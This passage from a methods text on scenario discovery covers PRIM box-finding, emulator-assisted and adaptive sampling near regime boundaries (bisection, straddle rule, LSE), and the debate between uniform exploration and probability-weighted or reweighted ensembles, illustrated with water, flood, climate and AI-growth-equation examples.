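With b₀ = −30 and b₁ = b₂ = 20, the estimate is 50% along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and 88% where both inputs are 0.8. The estimate changes gradually instead of jumping at a hard edge, and the analyst can add terms such as x₁x₂ to curve the boundary. The basic form assumes that each input affects the outcome in the same direction throughout its range, so it fails if trouble occurs only at middle values. Ter Horst and colleagues consider its advantages and drawbacks relative to PRIM still unclear.

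An easier first step is to plot the runs of interest for each pair of inputs in the box. If the runs form a diagonal band, the analyst can try adding a meaningful ratio or difference, such as demand divided by supply, as a column in the table.

### Separate regions and rare outcomes

PRIM finds several regions by "covering". After the analyst chooses a first box, the algorithm removes the runs inside it and searches the rest. The density of a second box is calculated only from the remaining runs, so if the two boxes overlap, it is better to recalculate their combined coverage and density on the full ensemble.

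The first step can be arbitrary when the failure regions are symmetrical. Suppose a plan fails if two inputs are both in the upper half of their ranges or both in the lower half. Half of all runs fail, and any slice of either input also contains half failures, so no first peel or first split helps. Chance differences among the design points then determine the first cut. Once PRIM has trimmed one end of one input, the matching end of the other contains a smaller share of failures, and the box moves toward a single corner. A second search can then find the other corner. CART can recover too, but it may need extra groups if its first split is not at the middle of the input's range.

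Rare outcomes are harder to explain because no algorithm can find a region that contains hardly any runs. If failures occupy 0.8% of the input space, 200 runs contain one or two failures. With a minimum box size of ten runs, a box that contains two failures has a density of at most 20%. Lowering the minimum would allow a purer box, but it would be based on only two runs.

The problem is worse with wide ranges. In one of van Droffelaar's tests, two small barrels sit in a space with 50 inputs, each ranging from −5 to 5. The barrels depend on six of the inputs and together occupy about 0.02% of the space, so a Latin hypercube of 10,000 runs would put about two runs in them. She used Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead, which pick each new run near earlier ones and move toward the outcome of interest. A method with a single chain found only one of the two barrels, because its steps were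 too short to reach the other. Such a search also clusters its runs, so the share of runs that are of interest no longer measures density in the usual sense.

### Moving the threshold

The line between runs of interest and the rest is often a judgment. The Inland Empire analysts drew it at 20% above the best estimate of cost, but 15% or 25% might have been just as defensible. If the outcome changes gradually, the box moves with the threshold. For y = x₁x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the results are:

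| A run is of interest if y is above | Expected runs of interest out of 200 | Each input must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.7 |

An analyst who reports only the first row may imply that something special happens at 0.5. If the outcome instead jumps from 10 to 50 at some boundary, any threshold between those values gives the same labels and the same box. Repeating the search with a few thresholds takes seconds and distinguishes the two cases. It also shows whether the same inputs keep appearing, which usually matters more than their exact limits.

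Some studies label the runs by grouping those with similar outcomes instead of applying a single threshold, and then look for the conditions behind each group. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* (Gerst et al., 2013) extended scenario discovery to several outcomes at once.

Reports of scenario discovery tend to leave out the analyst's choices. Pruyt and colleagues describe a published paper that mentions only PRIM, although the original analysis used many techniques. They recommend publishing the notebooks from the exploration. A report should at least include the threshold, the peel size, the minimum box size, the plot of candidate boxes and any conditions the analyst dropped by hand.

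### Searching an emulator's predictions

PRIM improves only slowly as runs are added, while some machine learning models can approximate a simulation well from a small ensemble. Vadim Arzamasov and Klemens Böhm combined PRIM with such models in REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios). The analyst fits an emulator, such as a random forest, to the existing runs, uses it to label a much larger set of points, and applies PRIM to those points.

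The gain comes from having more points in each box. If a box takes up 5% of the input space and its true density is 75%, about ten of 200 runs fall inside it, and the density estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 20,000 labeled points, about 1,000 fall inside the box and the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

But that smaller figure does not include the emulator's errors, which extra points do not reduce. If the original runs missed a failure region, the emulator will probably miss it too. Quasi-p-values calculated from emulated points are meaningless, because the analyst can make them as small as they like by adding points. The final coverage and density should therefore come from real runs.

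### Greenery and stress in Copenhagen

Torres Lahoz and colleagues applied PRIM and an emulator to a plan for adding vegetation along four walking routes in Greater Copenhagen. They predicted stress with a random forest trained on the responses of 20 people who watched videos of streets in Lisbon. The three uncertain inputs were the share of the view occupied by buildings, the share occupied by people, and the observer's extraversion. A run counted as a failure if predicted stress rose after the planting.

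The 200 Latin hypercube runs for each route produced 19 to 34 failures. On the Nørrebro route, PRIM's box contained 17 of the 19 failures and was defined by a building share above 17.3% and an extraversion score above 3.80. Buildings and extraversion also defined the box for Nordhavn. The main inputs were buildings and people at Nørreport, and people and extraversion at Hellerup.

The Nørrebro box has high coverage, at 89.5%, but the study doesn't give its density. The condition on extraversion alone keeps about 30% of the sampled range, or 61 runs, so the density could be as low as 28%. At that density, planting would still reduce stress in most of the box's futures.

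The exact limit of 3.80 may also depend on who happened to take part. A random forest can change its prediction only between values that occur in its training data, and 20 people supply at most 20 extraversion scores. The box describes the conditions for failure in the forest, which explained about half the variation in reported stress, so it is weaker evidence about Copenhagen's pedestrians.

The team also tried to get the same result for Nørrebro with fewer runs. They started with 100 runs, fitted a Gaussian process emulator, and added 50 runs inside or on the edges of the current PRIM box. The emulator then classified 192 of the original 200 futures correctly. Predicting success for every future would have been right for 181, so the emulator reduced the errors from 19 to 8. A version that added runs only on the edges classified 188 correctly.

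### How the design affects the boxes

The spacing of the runs limits how precisely the edges of a box can be located. Suppose a plan fails when three inputs are all above 0.75. Only runs in which the other two inputs are above 0.75 help locate the limit on the first, and a 200-run design has about 12 of those. They are spread over the first input's whole range, so neighboring runs are typically 8% of the range apart, and the limit could lie anywhere in the gap between the runs that fail and those that don't. Reporting it as "about 0.75" is more accurate than giving the software's three or four decimals. Extra runs near the edges of the box can narrow the gap.

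Accidental correlations between inputs can lead PRIM to restrict the wrong input. If high values of x₁ cause failures and x₂ happens to rise with x₁, peeling low values of x₂ removes many of the same runs as peeling low values of x₁. The risk is mainly in small designs.

The scale used to sample an input changes the density of a box, just as it changes the overall failure rate. In the earlier example, the input ranges from 1 to 100 and failures occur below 10. A box containing all values below 20 has a density of 47% with even sampling and 77% with log-even sampling, though its coverage is 100% in both cases. Density is therefore a share of the runs in a particular design, and not necessarily a probability.

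Repeated runs cause a similar problem for the significance tests. If an analyst runs a stochastic model ten times at each of 20 input combinations, the quasi-p-value calculation counts the results as 200 independent observations, although the design contains only 20 different points. The analyst can avoid this by using one row per combination, labeled by its average outcome or share of failures.

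When some choices rule out others, Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, recommend simple random sampling of the allowed combinations. PRIM's boxes are still rectangular, so a box can include combinations that can't occur. This doesn't affect its coverage or density, which are calculated only from actual runs, but anyone who writes a scenario from the box should check that the scenario is possible.

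## Placing new runs near a regime boundary

A regime boundary is the surface in the input space across which a model's behavior changes in kind. Extra runs can sharpen the edges of a PRIM box, but spreading them evenly wastes most of them, because they land far from the boundary. Adaptive sampling uses the outcomes of earlier runs to place new ones close to it.

### Bisection with one input

A growth equation with one uncertain input shows how much this can save. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it to study AI systems that speed up AI research:

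dA/dt = kAʳ.

Here A is a measure of AI capability, k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year, and r is between 0.8 and 1.2. Adding up the time needed for each small gain in A gives the time to grow 1,000-fold:

T = (1000^(1−r) − 1) / [k(1 − r)],

or ln(1000)/k when r is exactly 1. This is 29.8 years at r = 0.8, 13.8 years at r = 1 and 7.5 years at r = 1.2.

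To find the r at which it takes ten years, the analyst can use bisection, which tests the middle of the interval and keeps the half that still contains the change:

| r tested | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Boundary lies between | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 29.8 and 7.5 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 13.8 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 9.98 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | 11.7 | 1.05 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
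| 1.075 | 10.8 | 1.075 and 1.1 | 0.025 |

The true value is about 1.099. Bisection took six runs to narrow the interval to 0.025, while even spacing would have taken 17. Ten more bisection runs would make the interval 1,024 times narrower, a width that would take more than 16,000 evenly spaced runs to reach.

Bisection requires only knowing which side of the boundary each run falls on, so it works even if the outcome jumps there. But it assumes that the interval contains a single boundary and that the model is deterministic. In a stochastic model, one unlucky run can make the analyst discard the half that contains the boundary.

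### Practical and mathematical boundaries

The boundary at 1.099 is practical because it depends on the analyst's question. If the question is about million-fold growth in ten years, the boundary moves to about 1.18. For the original question, it moves to 1.0 if k is 0.69 instead of 0.5.

The equation also has a mathematical boundary at r = 1, whatever the value of k. A stays finite when r is at or below 1, but when r is above 1 it becomes infinite after 1/[k(r − 1)] years, which is 10 years at r = 1.2, 20 years at r = 1.1 and 200 years at r = 1.01. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real infinity and assumes that the equation stops describing reality before that point.

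A run can be past one boundary but not the other. At r = 1.05, the equation reaches infinity after 40 years, but 1,000-fold growth takes more than ten. The time to grow 1,000-fold also changes smoothly across r = 1, from 13.86 years at 0.999 to 13.77 at 1.001, so a search based on that outcome wouldn't find the mathematical boundary. Neither would a 50-year simulation at r = 1.01. The analyst has to derive the boundary from the equation, and it may not apply to other growth laws, some of which outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite.

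### Using an emulator with many inputs

If k is uncertain too, the ten-year boundary becomes a curve. It passes through k = 1.49 at r = 0.8, k = 0.69 at r = 1 and k = 0.37 at r = 1.2. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, explain that bisection does not extend easily here, because the solutions form a surface instead of a single point. The analyst could bisect along one input for many settings of the others, but with six inputs, ten values for each of the other five would require 100,000 searches.

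The usual solution is a Gaussian process emulator. For any untried input combination x, it gives a predicted outcome m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near existing runs and grows with distance from them. If h is the threshold, the emulator's estimate of the chance that the outcome exceeds it is

p(x) = Φ([m(x) − h]/s(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure is:

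1. Run a space-filling design.
2. Fit the emulator to all the runs so far.
3. Calculate m and s for a large number of candidate points, and score each candidate.
4. Run the model at the candidate with the best score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out or the estimated boundary stops moving.

An obvious score is the chance of putting the candidate on the wrong side of the threshold, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Bryan and colleagues found that this works badly. Once the search finds a point near the boundary, it keeps choosing points right beside it and never explores the rest. They proposed the straddle rule instead, which picks the candidate with the largest value of

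1.96 s(x) − |m(x) − h|.

The first term rewards uncertainty and the second penalizes distance from the threshold. A negative score means that the threshold lies outside the emulator's 95% interval. They also tested the product of the two quantities that matter,

min(p, 1 − p) × s(x).

Here is how the rules would score three candidates when the threshold is ten years:

| Candidate | Prediction, m | Uncertainty, s | Chance of wrong side | Straddle | Product |
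|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside an old run, on the estimated boundary | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| In a gap, fairly near the boundary | 12 | 2 | 0.16 | 1.92 | 0.32 |
| In a larger gap, far from the boundary | 25 | 4 | 0.0001 | −7.16 | 0.0004 |

Ranking candidates only by the chance of a wrong classification selects the first, where a run would add almost no information, while ranking only by uncertainty selects the third, which is almost certainly on the slow side. The straddle rule and the product both select the second.

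The emulator should predict a graded outcome where possible, such as years to grow 1,000-fold, rather than a yes-or-no label. Bryan and colleagues did this when searching for combinations of seven cosmological parameters that fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Most combinations had a confidence level of zero, so confidence level couldn't distinguish a poor fit from a terrible one, and they modeled the size of the misfit instead.

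### How many runs it saves

Bryan and colleagues counted how many runs each rule needed to classify 99% of test points correctly with two inputs, or 95% with four:

| Rule | Two inputs, smooth | Two inputs, with jumps | Four inputs, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Largest uncertainty | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Most doubtful side | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
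| Product | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Choosing the most uncertain point spreads the runs fairly evenly, so it is the best stand-in here for a space-filling design. The straddle rule needed about half as many runs as this method on the smooth functions and less than a quarter as many on the function with jumps.

On the cosmology problem, the researchers compared about 600,000 runs with an earlier grid of 5.6 million. Their runs included 5,488 in a region of well-fitting values that the grid had missed. The straddle rule may not have found this region, however, because the search started from several hundred thousand random runs.

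Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, added a stopping rule and a guarantee. Their algorithm, LSE, keeps an interval for the outcome at each candidate point and narrows it as runs accumulate. When the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, within a chosen tolerance, the algorithm classifies that point and stops considering it. The next run goes to the unclassified point with the largest ambiguity,

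min(upper limit − h, h − lower limit).

If each interval is m ± 1.96s, this is identical to the straddle rule. The guarantee gives an upper bound on the number of runs LSE needs, and halving the tolerance raises that bound roughly fourfold. The guarantee holds only if the outcome behaves like a draw from the Gaussian process the analyst assumed.

In tests on internet delays and algae in Lake Zurich, LSE and the straddle rule performed about equally well, and both clearly beat choosing the most uncertain point. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) also describes their performance as often similar and notes that LSE needs a fixed list of candidate points, while the straddle rule can search a continuous space.

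Gotovos and colleagues also showed how to choose runs in batches, which helps if the analyst has many processors. Taking the 30 highest scores produces clusters of nearly identical runs. Instead, the program can choose one point, reduce s around it as if the run were complete, and then choose the next. This works because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the runs are, not on their outcomes. Batches of 30 chosen this way performed almost as well as runs chosen one at a time.

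The straddle rule failed when the threshold was a percentage of the unknown maximum outcome. The search settled on a wrong estimate of the maximum and never corrected it. The same could happen to an analyst who defines failure relative to the best result found so far.

To better balance exploration and refinement, *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the fixed 1.96 with the square root of a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. That value is above 1.96 only about 15% of the time, so most runs refine the known boundary and a few reach farther into uncertain areas.

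### Searching for new behaviors

The straddle rule needs a threshold, but analysts sometimes don't yet know what kinds of behavior a model can produce. Islam and Pruyt (2016), in *Scenario generation using adaptive sampling*, point out that an ordinary design is not guaranteed to reveal them all. They developed a method for models of change over time that uses the outcomes so far to decide where to sample next. It measures the "roughness" of each simulated path to describe how complex its behavior is. According to Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery* page, this measure can direct new runs toward interesting parts of the output range.

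Islam and Pruyt demonstrated the method on a model of resource scarcity. An earlier conference paper, *Adaptive sampling to explore the behavioral spectrum of system dynamics models*, reports that the method produced more distinct behaviors than random sampling on a model of metal scarcity. Once the search has found a behavior of interest, the analyst can define a threshold for it and use the straddle rule to locate its boundary.

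Researchers also use other emulators to guide runs. *Exploring the behavior space of agent-based simulation models* (Edali and Yücel, 2019) uses random forests, which can predict categories of behavior as well as numbers.

### Missing a second region

Adaptive sampling refines what the first runs found. Suppose a second failure region takes up 1% of the input space, and the analyst has 200 runs. If the first 50 runs are random and the other 150 all go to the boundary of a region already found, the chance of missing the second region is 60%. It would be 13% if all 200 runs were random.

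Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, see no obvious reason why their own method would discover a separate region that the initial design had missed. Even on a single connected boundary, a wavy one with two inputs, two common rules that sample close to the current estimate missed whole stretches and traced the boundary less accurately than evenly spread runs did. On an even wavier boundary, evenly spread runs were the best choice early on, and the researchers suggest a larger initial design for such cases.

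A simple safeguard is to keep exploring by pairing every run at the emulator's most uncertain point with a space-filling run, as Koratikere, Leifsson and colleagues (2025) do in *Adaptive Global Modeling using Neural Networks with Deep Ensembles and Space-filling Sequences*. If the analyst in the example splits the last 150 runs this way, the chance of missing the second region falls from 60% to 28%. In the paper's test on a function with three inputs, the paired method gave the most consistent results, although space-filling runs alone had a slightly lower typical error.

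### Smoothing over a jump

Most Gaussian process emulators assume that the outcome changes gradually. In the earlier threshold example, it jumps from 10 to 50. If runs at x = 0.5 and x = 0.7 fall on opposite sides of that jump, an emulator that draws a nearly straight line between them puts the boundary at 0.525 for a threshold of 15 and at 0.675 for a threshold of 45, although the true boundary is the same for both.

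This also misplaces new runs. With a threshold of 15, the next run may go to 0.525. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, that run leaves an average uncertain interval of 0.156, compared with 0.1 for a run at its middle.

Betti and colleagues tested this on a model of a genetic switch with four inputs, in which one of two proteins ends up dominant. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the predicted region's coverage and density. The Gaussian process methods started from 30 runs and added up to 220 more, but never reached 0.95 from any starting design. On a model of a ball that rolls into one of two valleys, the straddle rule did well at first but never reached 0.97.

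Their alternative uses a classifier, which learns only which side of the boundary each run is on. The program moves candidate points along the estimated boundary, then selects a well-spaced batch from them. On the genetic switch, this was the only method that reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of trials. Bryan and colleagues' good results on a function with jumps are consistent with this, because their emulator assumed less smoothness and they allowed far more runs.

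If the outcome might jump, the analyst should plot it along a line that crosses the estimated boundary. A sudden change between neighboring runs is a reason to switch to a classifier or bisect the interval between the two runs.

### Shares of runs lose their meaning

Adaptive runs cluster near the boundary on purpose, so the raw share of runs on each side depends on the path of the search and doesn't estimate that side's share of the input space. In the growth example, r is above the ten-year boundary in 25.2% of the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Two of the six bisection runs, or 33%, are above it. Four more steps all land below it, which lowers the share to 20%.

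One correction is to weight each run by the share of the input space that lies closer to it than to any other run. With six runs this gives 28%, and with ten it gives 25.2%. With several inputs, the analyst can estimate these weights by scattering many random points over the cube and counting how many are nearest to each run, but the result is rough if there are few runs.

Another option is to calculate shares from the emulator. *Efficient uncertainty quantification using sequential sampling-based neural networks* (Koratikere, Leifsson and colleagues, 2023) uses adaptive runs only to train the emulator, then samples the emulator evenly. On a three-input test function, 50 initial runs and 70 adaptive ones gave a mean and standard deviation close to those from direct sampling, which took about a million samples to settle. As with REDS, these shares include the emulator's errors.

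The safest approach is to label each run as initial or adaptive when saving it. The analyst can then use all the runs to locate the boundary, but only the initial space-filling runs to calculate failure rates and the coverage and density of a PRIM box. The same applies to runs from searches for new behaviors, because those searches overrepresent rare behaviors by design.

### When the model is cheap

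None of this is necessary for the growth equation, because a laptop can evaluate its formula a million times in about a second, enough to map the whole boundary in r and k on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid.

For other models, the analyst should compare the time a run takes with the time needed to choose it. If adaptive sampling halves the number of runs, it saves computing time only when a run takes longer than choosing it. In the cosmology study, choosing a run took 20 seconds and making it took about three minutes, so adaptive sampling was worthwhile. If a run had taken a hundredth of a second, the analyst could have made 2,000 evenly spread runs in the time it took to choose one adaptively. Evenly spread runs can also proceed all at once, while adaptive runs have to wait for earlier results.

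Even when a model is fast, if it has many inputs, an evenly spread ensemble may not locate the boundary precisely enough. The analyst can narrow it down without an emulator by making a large space-filling ensemble, picking 1,000 pairs of neighboring runs with different outcomes, and bisecting ten times along the line between each pair. This takes 10,000 extra runs, or ten seconds at a millisecond each, and makes every gap about 1,000 times narrower. Bisection also works when the outcome jumps at the boundary.

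## Uniform exploration and probability-weighted sampling

An agency that knows the conditions under which its plan fails still has to decide whether to change the plan. That decision seems to depend on how likely those conditions are, which an evenly spread ensemble doesn't show. Some analysts, called explorers here, prefer to map the failures first and consider probabilities afterwards, while probabilists want to include probabilities from the start.

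### The case for exploring first

In conventional decision analysis, experts supply a probability distribution for every uncertain input, and the analyst looks for the plan with the best average result. Under deep uncertainty, the parties may never settle on those distributions. Lempert and colleagues therefore first find the futures in which a promising plan fails, then ask how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different plan. They consider this reversed order consistent with Bayesian probability theory.

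This can prevent unnecessary arguments about probabilities. In the Inland Empire study, three of the six inputs explained the failures, so arguing at length about the probabilities of the other three would not have helped. Lempert and colleagues add that decision makers are often more comfortable judging likelihoods when choosing between specific plans than in the abstract.

Settling on probabilities early can also hide a weakness, because the plan with the best average may do very badly in a future that the experts considered unlikely. *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) raises a similar concern about water supply. A standard rule is to invest until the last dollar spent buys a dollar's worth of risk reduction, but a system built that way may not be robust if the climate changes. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*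 (2015), by Herman, Reed and colleagues, describes a shift in the field toward finding the vulnerable scenarios before assigning likelihoods.

### How likely would failure have to be?

Suppose plan A fails, at a cost of $25 million, whenever an input x is above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plan B never fails but costs $10 million more. B is then $15 million better in the failure region and $10 million worse elsewhere. If p is the probability of the failure region, B has the lower average cost when 15p is greater than 10(1 − p), which means when p is above 40%. In general, the threshold is

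p* = c/(c + g),

where g is B's average gain inside the region and c is its average extra cost outside it. Two people who put the probability at 50% and 80% can both choose B without settling their disagreement. If they put it at 30% and 50%, they have to settle it.

Lempert and colleagues made this calculation for a model of global growth and pollution in the 21st century. Their leading plan, Safety Valve, aimed to stop emissions per unit of output from rising, but relaxed that goal if meeting it cost more than 1% of GDP. They scored plans by regret, how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in the same future.

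From a Latin hypercube of 5,000 points, they kept the 2,278 futures with plausible populations. Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of these. The best alternative in those 51 futures set somewhat looser limits but enforced them whatever the cost. The researchers then supposed that each failing future was φ times as likely as each of the others, so that the failing futures had a total probability of

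p = 51φ/(2,227 + 51φ).

The alternative became the better choice when φ reached nearly 10, a total probability of about 19%. When the analysis allowed for an unexpected technological advance, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the threshold for φ fell to about 5, a total probability of about 12%.

The researchers reported odds because studies suggest that people grasp them more easily than probabilities. But the total probability is safer to report, because odds of this kind depend on how many harmless futures the ensemble contains. Doubling that number without changing the average regrets would have raised the threshold from 10 to 20 but left the total probability at 19%.

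Thresholds work best with two plans and one failure region. With more plans and regions, the parties need several probabilities, which brings them closer to specifying the full probability distribution that advocates of uniform exploration wanted to postpone.

### The case for weights

Probabilists reply that nobody can choose a plan without weighting the futures somehow. Anyone who chooses plan A in the example to keep average costs down implicitly assumes that the probability of failure is below 40%.

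An even spread doesn't avoid the problem either, because it is itself a probability distribution. It treats equal intervals of each input as equally likely and all the inputs as independent, which Moallemi and colleagues describe as common. The result also depends on the scale, since values spread evenly over time are not spread evenly over speed. The Safety Valve calculation also contains such judgments. The researchers gave more than half of the futures a weight of zero by discarding them as implausible, and they acknowledge in a note that they treated all futures within each group as equally likely.

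An even spread can make a plan look fragile by giving a lot of influence to extreme combinations that hardly anyone expects. Suppose experts think an input follows a symmetric triangular distribution, with values near the middle of its range most likely. The top tenth of the range then has a probability of 2%, compared with 10% under an even spread. The chance that three such inputs are all in their top tenths is 1 in 125,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under an even spread.

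Assuming that inputs are independent can also make combined extremes look too rare. If two inputs always rise and fall together, both are in their top tenth 10% of the time, but sampling them evenly and independently puts only 1% of the runs there.

Ross cites a related criticism from risk assessment, that nonprobabilistic versions of one scenario method don't guarantee conservative risk estimates. He accepts that the shares he reports are frequencies over runs, not probabilities.

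Uniform sampling isn't neutral, as the probabilists argue, but that doesn't mean the parties must agree on a distribution before the first run. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold at which the preferred choice changes, the estimates all lead to the same choice.

### Choosing the points and choosing the distribution

The dispute is about the distribution of the inputs, not the method of drawing points. A Latin hypercube can follow any distribution. The analyst draws the usual coordinates u between 0 and 1 and converts each one with

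x = F⁻¹(u),

where F(x) is the probability that the input is at or below x. This cuts the input's range into slices of equal probability instead of equal width. For a density of 2x, F(x) is x², so x is the square root of u. With 200 runs, exactly 102 then have x above 0.7, compared with 60 under an even spread. The same conversion works for Sobol' points.

*Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) combines both approaches in one design, in a study of floods on the Po River in Italy. The researchers evenly sampled the water levels at which levees break, because they considered those levels deeply uncertain. For the relation between water depth and damage, they used a bell-shaped distribution based on data from an earlier flood. They drew floods on two tributaries to match the flood on the main river, since the three tend to occur together.

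### Tests of whether the distribution matters

*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, by Julianne Quinn and colleagues, is the Colorado River study mentioned earlier. It compared four designs across hundreds of water-rights holders in the upper basin. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, both the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of which factors to monitor could vary starkly between designs. Because nobody can know which set of futures is most plausible, the researchers advise planners to use several competing sets. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes from this work that there is "no strictly neutral way to explore" such problems and that analysts should vary the design itself. Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed (2021) followed up by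 applying rival designs to farm water shortages in *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages*.

The four Colorado designs differed in their ranges as well as in how likely they made each value, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the probabilities. Reis and Shortridge (2020) came closer with a study of a reservoir system in Ethiopia. They repeated the whole Robust Decision Making procedure with four kinds of distribution for the climate and economic inputs: uniform, normal, and a wider version of each. The wider distributions gave lower robustness scores because they included harsher futures, not because the reservoir had become a worse investment. The choice of distribution could also change the conditions that scenario discovery identified as harmful. Reis and Shortridge still recommended wide, uniform distributions for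 exploration.

A different distribution doesn't always change the decision. McPhail and colleagues found that the choice of futures changed robustness scores much more than it changed the ranking of plans for a polluted lake. They also describe an airport study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when future demand varied over a narrow range, but lost when the range was wide.

Babich Morrow (2025), in *From climate risk to action*, argues that analysts should test whether the best decision changes, not just whether the estimated risk does. The decision also depends on uncertain features of the options, such as their cost. In the example with plans A and B, raising B's extra cost from $10 million to $15 million would move the threshold from 40% to 60%, even if beliefs about x stayed the same.

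### Reweighting an ensemble

Repeating an analysis for every distribution takes a lot of computing. In 1987 Beckman and McKay, two of the researchers behind the Latin hypercube, proposed a cheaper method that keeps the existing runs and gives each one a weight,

wᵢ = f(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ).

Here f is the target density, which describes someone's beliefs about the inputs, and h is the density the analyst used to draw the runs. The weighted share of failures is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the total weight of all runs.

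Suppose ten runs are spaced evenly at x = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and someone believes that x has density 2x. The sampling density is 1 everywhere, so the weights are 0.1, 0.3, ..., 1.9, which add up to 10. Plan A fails in the three runs above 0.7, whose weights of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 add up to 5.1. The raw share of failures is therefore 30%, but the weighted share is 51%, which is also the exact probability, 1 − 0.7². The 40% threshold lies between the two shares, so someone should choose plan A if they believe x is uniformly distributed and plan B if they believe it has density 2x.

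Unequal weights reduce precision, because a few runs count for more than the rest. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

The squared weights in the example add up to 13.3, so the effective sample size is 100/13.3 = 7.5, or 75% of the runs. At that ratio, an ensemble of 200 runs would have an effective size of 150. If the runs were random draws, the weighted share would have a standard error of about four percentage points. A space-filling design usually has a smaller error, so the formula tends to overstate it.

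Weights can also be based on evidence. Moallemi and colleagues describe a method from hydrology that weights each combination of inputs by how well the model reproduces observations when run with those inputs.

The Po River study shows how much reweighting can reveal. Ciullo and colleagues made 4,500 runs with Sobol' points for each of three options, which were to do nothing, raise certain levees or strengthen them. They then applied 15 beliefs about how high the water gets before a levee breaks. Each belief was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, and the means ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 meters below the top of the levee. The table gives the share of runs in which damage stayed below a fixed limit:

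| Area | Best two options, even weights | Best option under the 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthen 100%, raise 80% | Strengthen, in all 15 |
| 2 | Strengthen 81%, raise or do nothing 75% | Raise, in all 15 |
| 3 | Raise 79%, do nothing 74% | Raise, in all 15 |
| 4 | Raise 76%, do nothing 74% | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if strong |
| 5 | Do nothing 74%, raise 72% | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if strong |

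Strengthening a levee can increase damage elsewhere, because water that would have escaped there continues downstream or floods the opposite bank. The best option was the same under every distribution in areas 1 and 3. In areas 4 and 5, the leading options were only two percentage points apart under even weights, so unsurprisingly their order changed under some beliefs. More strikingly, the option that came first in area 2 under even weights did not do so under any of the 15 beliefs.

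### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't account for values outside the sampled range. If someone believes that x has a 10% chance of being above that range, the weighted result omits that 10%. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this omission, since it's calculated only from the existing runs. The analyst should calculate how much of the target distribution lies outside the range and report it separately.

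The loss of precision also multiplies across inputs. If several independent inputs each have a target density of 2x, the effective size of a 200-run ensemble shrinks quickly:

| Inputs reweighted | Share of runs kept | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 150 |
| 2 | 56% | 113 |
| 6 | 18% | 36 |
| 10 | 6% | 11 |
| 20 | 0.3% | fewer than one |

Reweighting to a narrow distribution reduces the effective sample size even more. For a normal distribution well inside an evenly sampled range, the fraction kept is about 3.5 times the standard deviation divided by the width of the range. The beliefs about the levees had a standard deviation of 0.3 meters on a 2-meter range, so reweighting a single stretch of levee leaves an effective size of about 53% of the 4,500 runs. Reweighting seven stretches independently would leave an effective size of about 54 runs, and the model has 52 stretches. A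 reader should find out how many stretches the researchers reweighted at once before relying on the surprising result for area 2.

One partial remedy is to reweight only the inputs that affect the outcome. When the inputs are independent, weights on the other inputs add noise without changing the answer.

The effective size can look adequate even when a probable region has too few runs. Suppose two of 200 evenly spread runs fall in a region that takes up 1% of the input space, and someone gives that region a probability of 20%. The effective size is 43, but everything the analyst knows about the region comes from those two runs. More runs there would fix the problem.

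The starting distribution also matters. Reweighting an even spread to the density 2x keeps 75% of the runs, however many there are. Reweighting in the opposite direction keeps about 53% of 200 runs and only 25% of a million, because a design drawn from the density 2x has few runs near zero and those runs need very large weights. An even spread is therefore a good first design even for a probabilist who expects to consider several beliefs, provided none is very narrow.

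### What each kind of ensemble supports

With an evenly spread ensemble, the analyst can say that plan A fails when x is above 0.7, and that plan B has the lower average cost if the probability of x exceeding 0.7 is more than 40%. An analyst who states the ranges and scales can also say that A failed in 60 of 200 runs. Calling this a 30% chance of failure treats the even spread as a belief about what is likely in the real world. Elder and colleagues similarly distinguish between saying that modeled wind power was 20–50% higher under a policy and saying that the policy would increase wind power by that amount.

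After reweighting, the analyst can say that the chance of failure is 51% if x has density 2x, and should report the effective sample size with that estimate.

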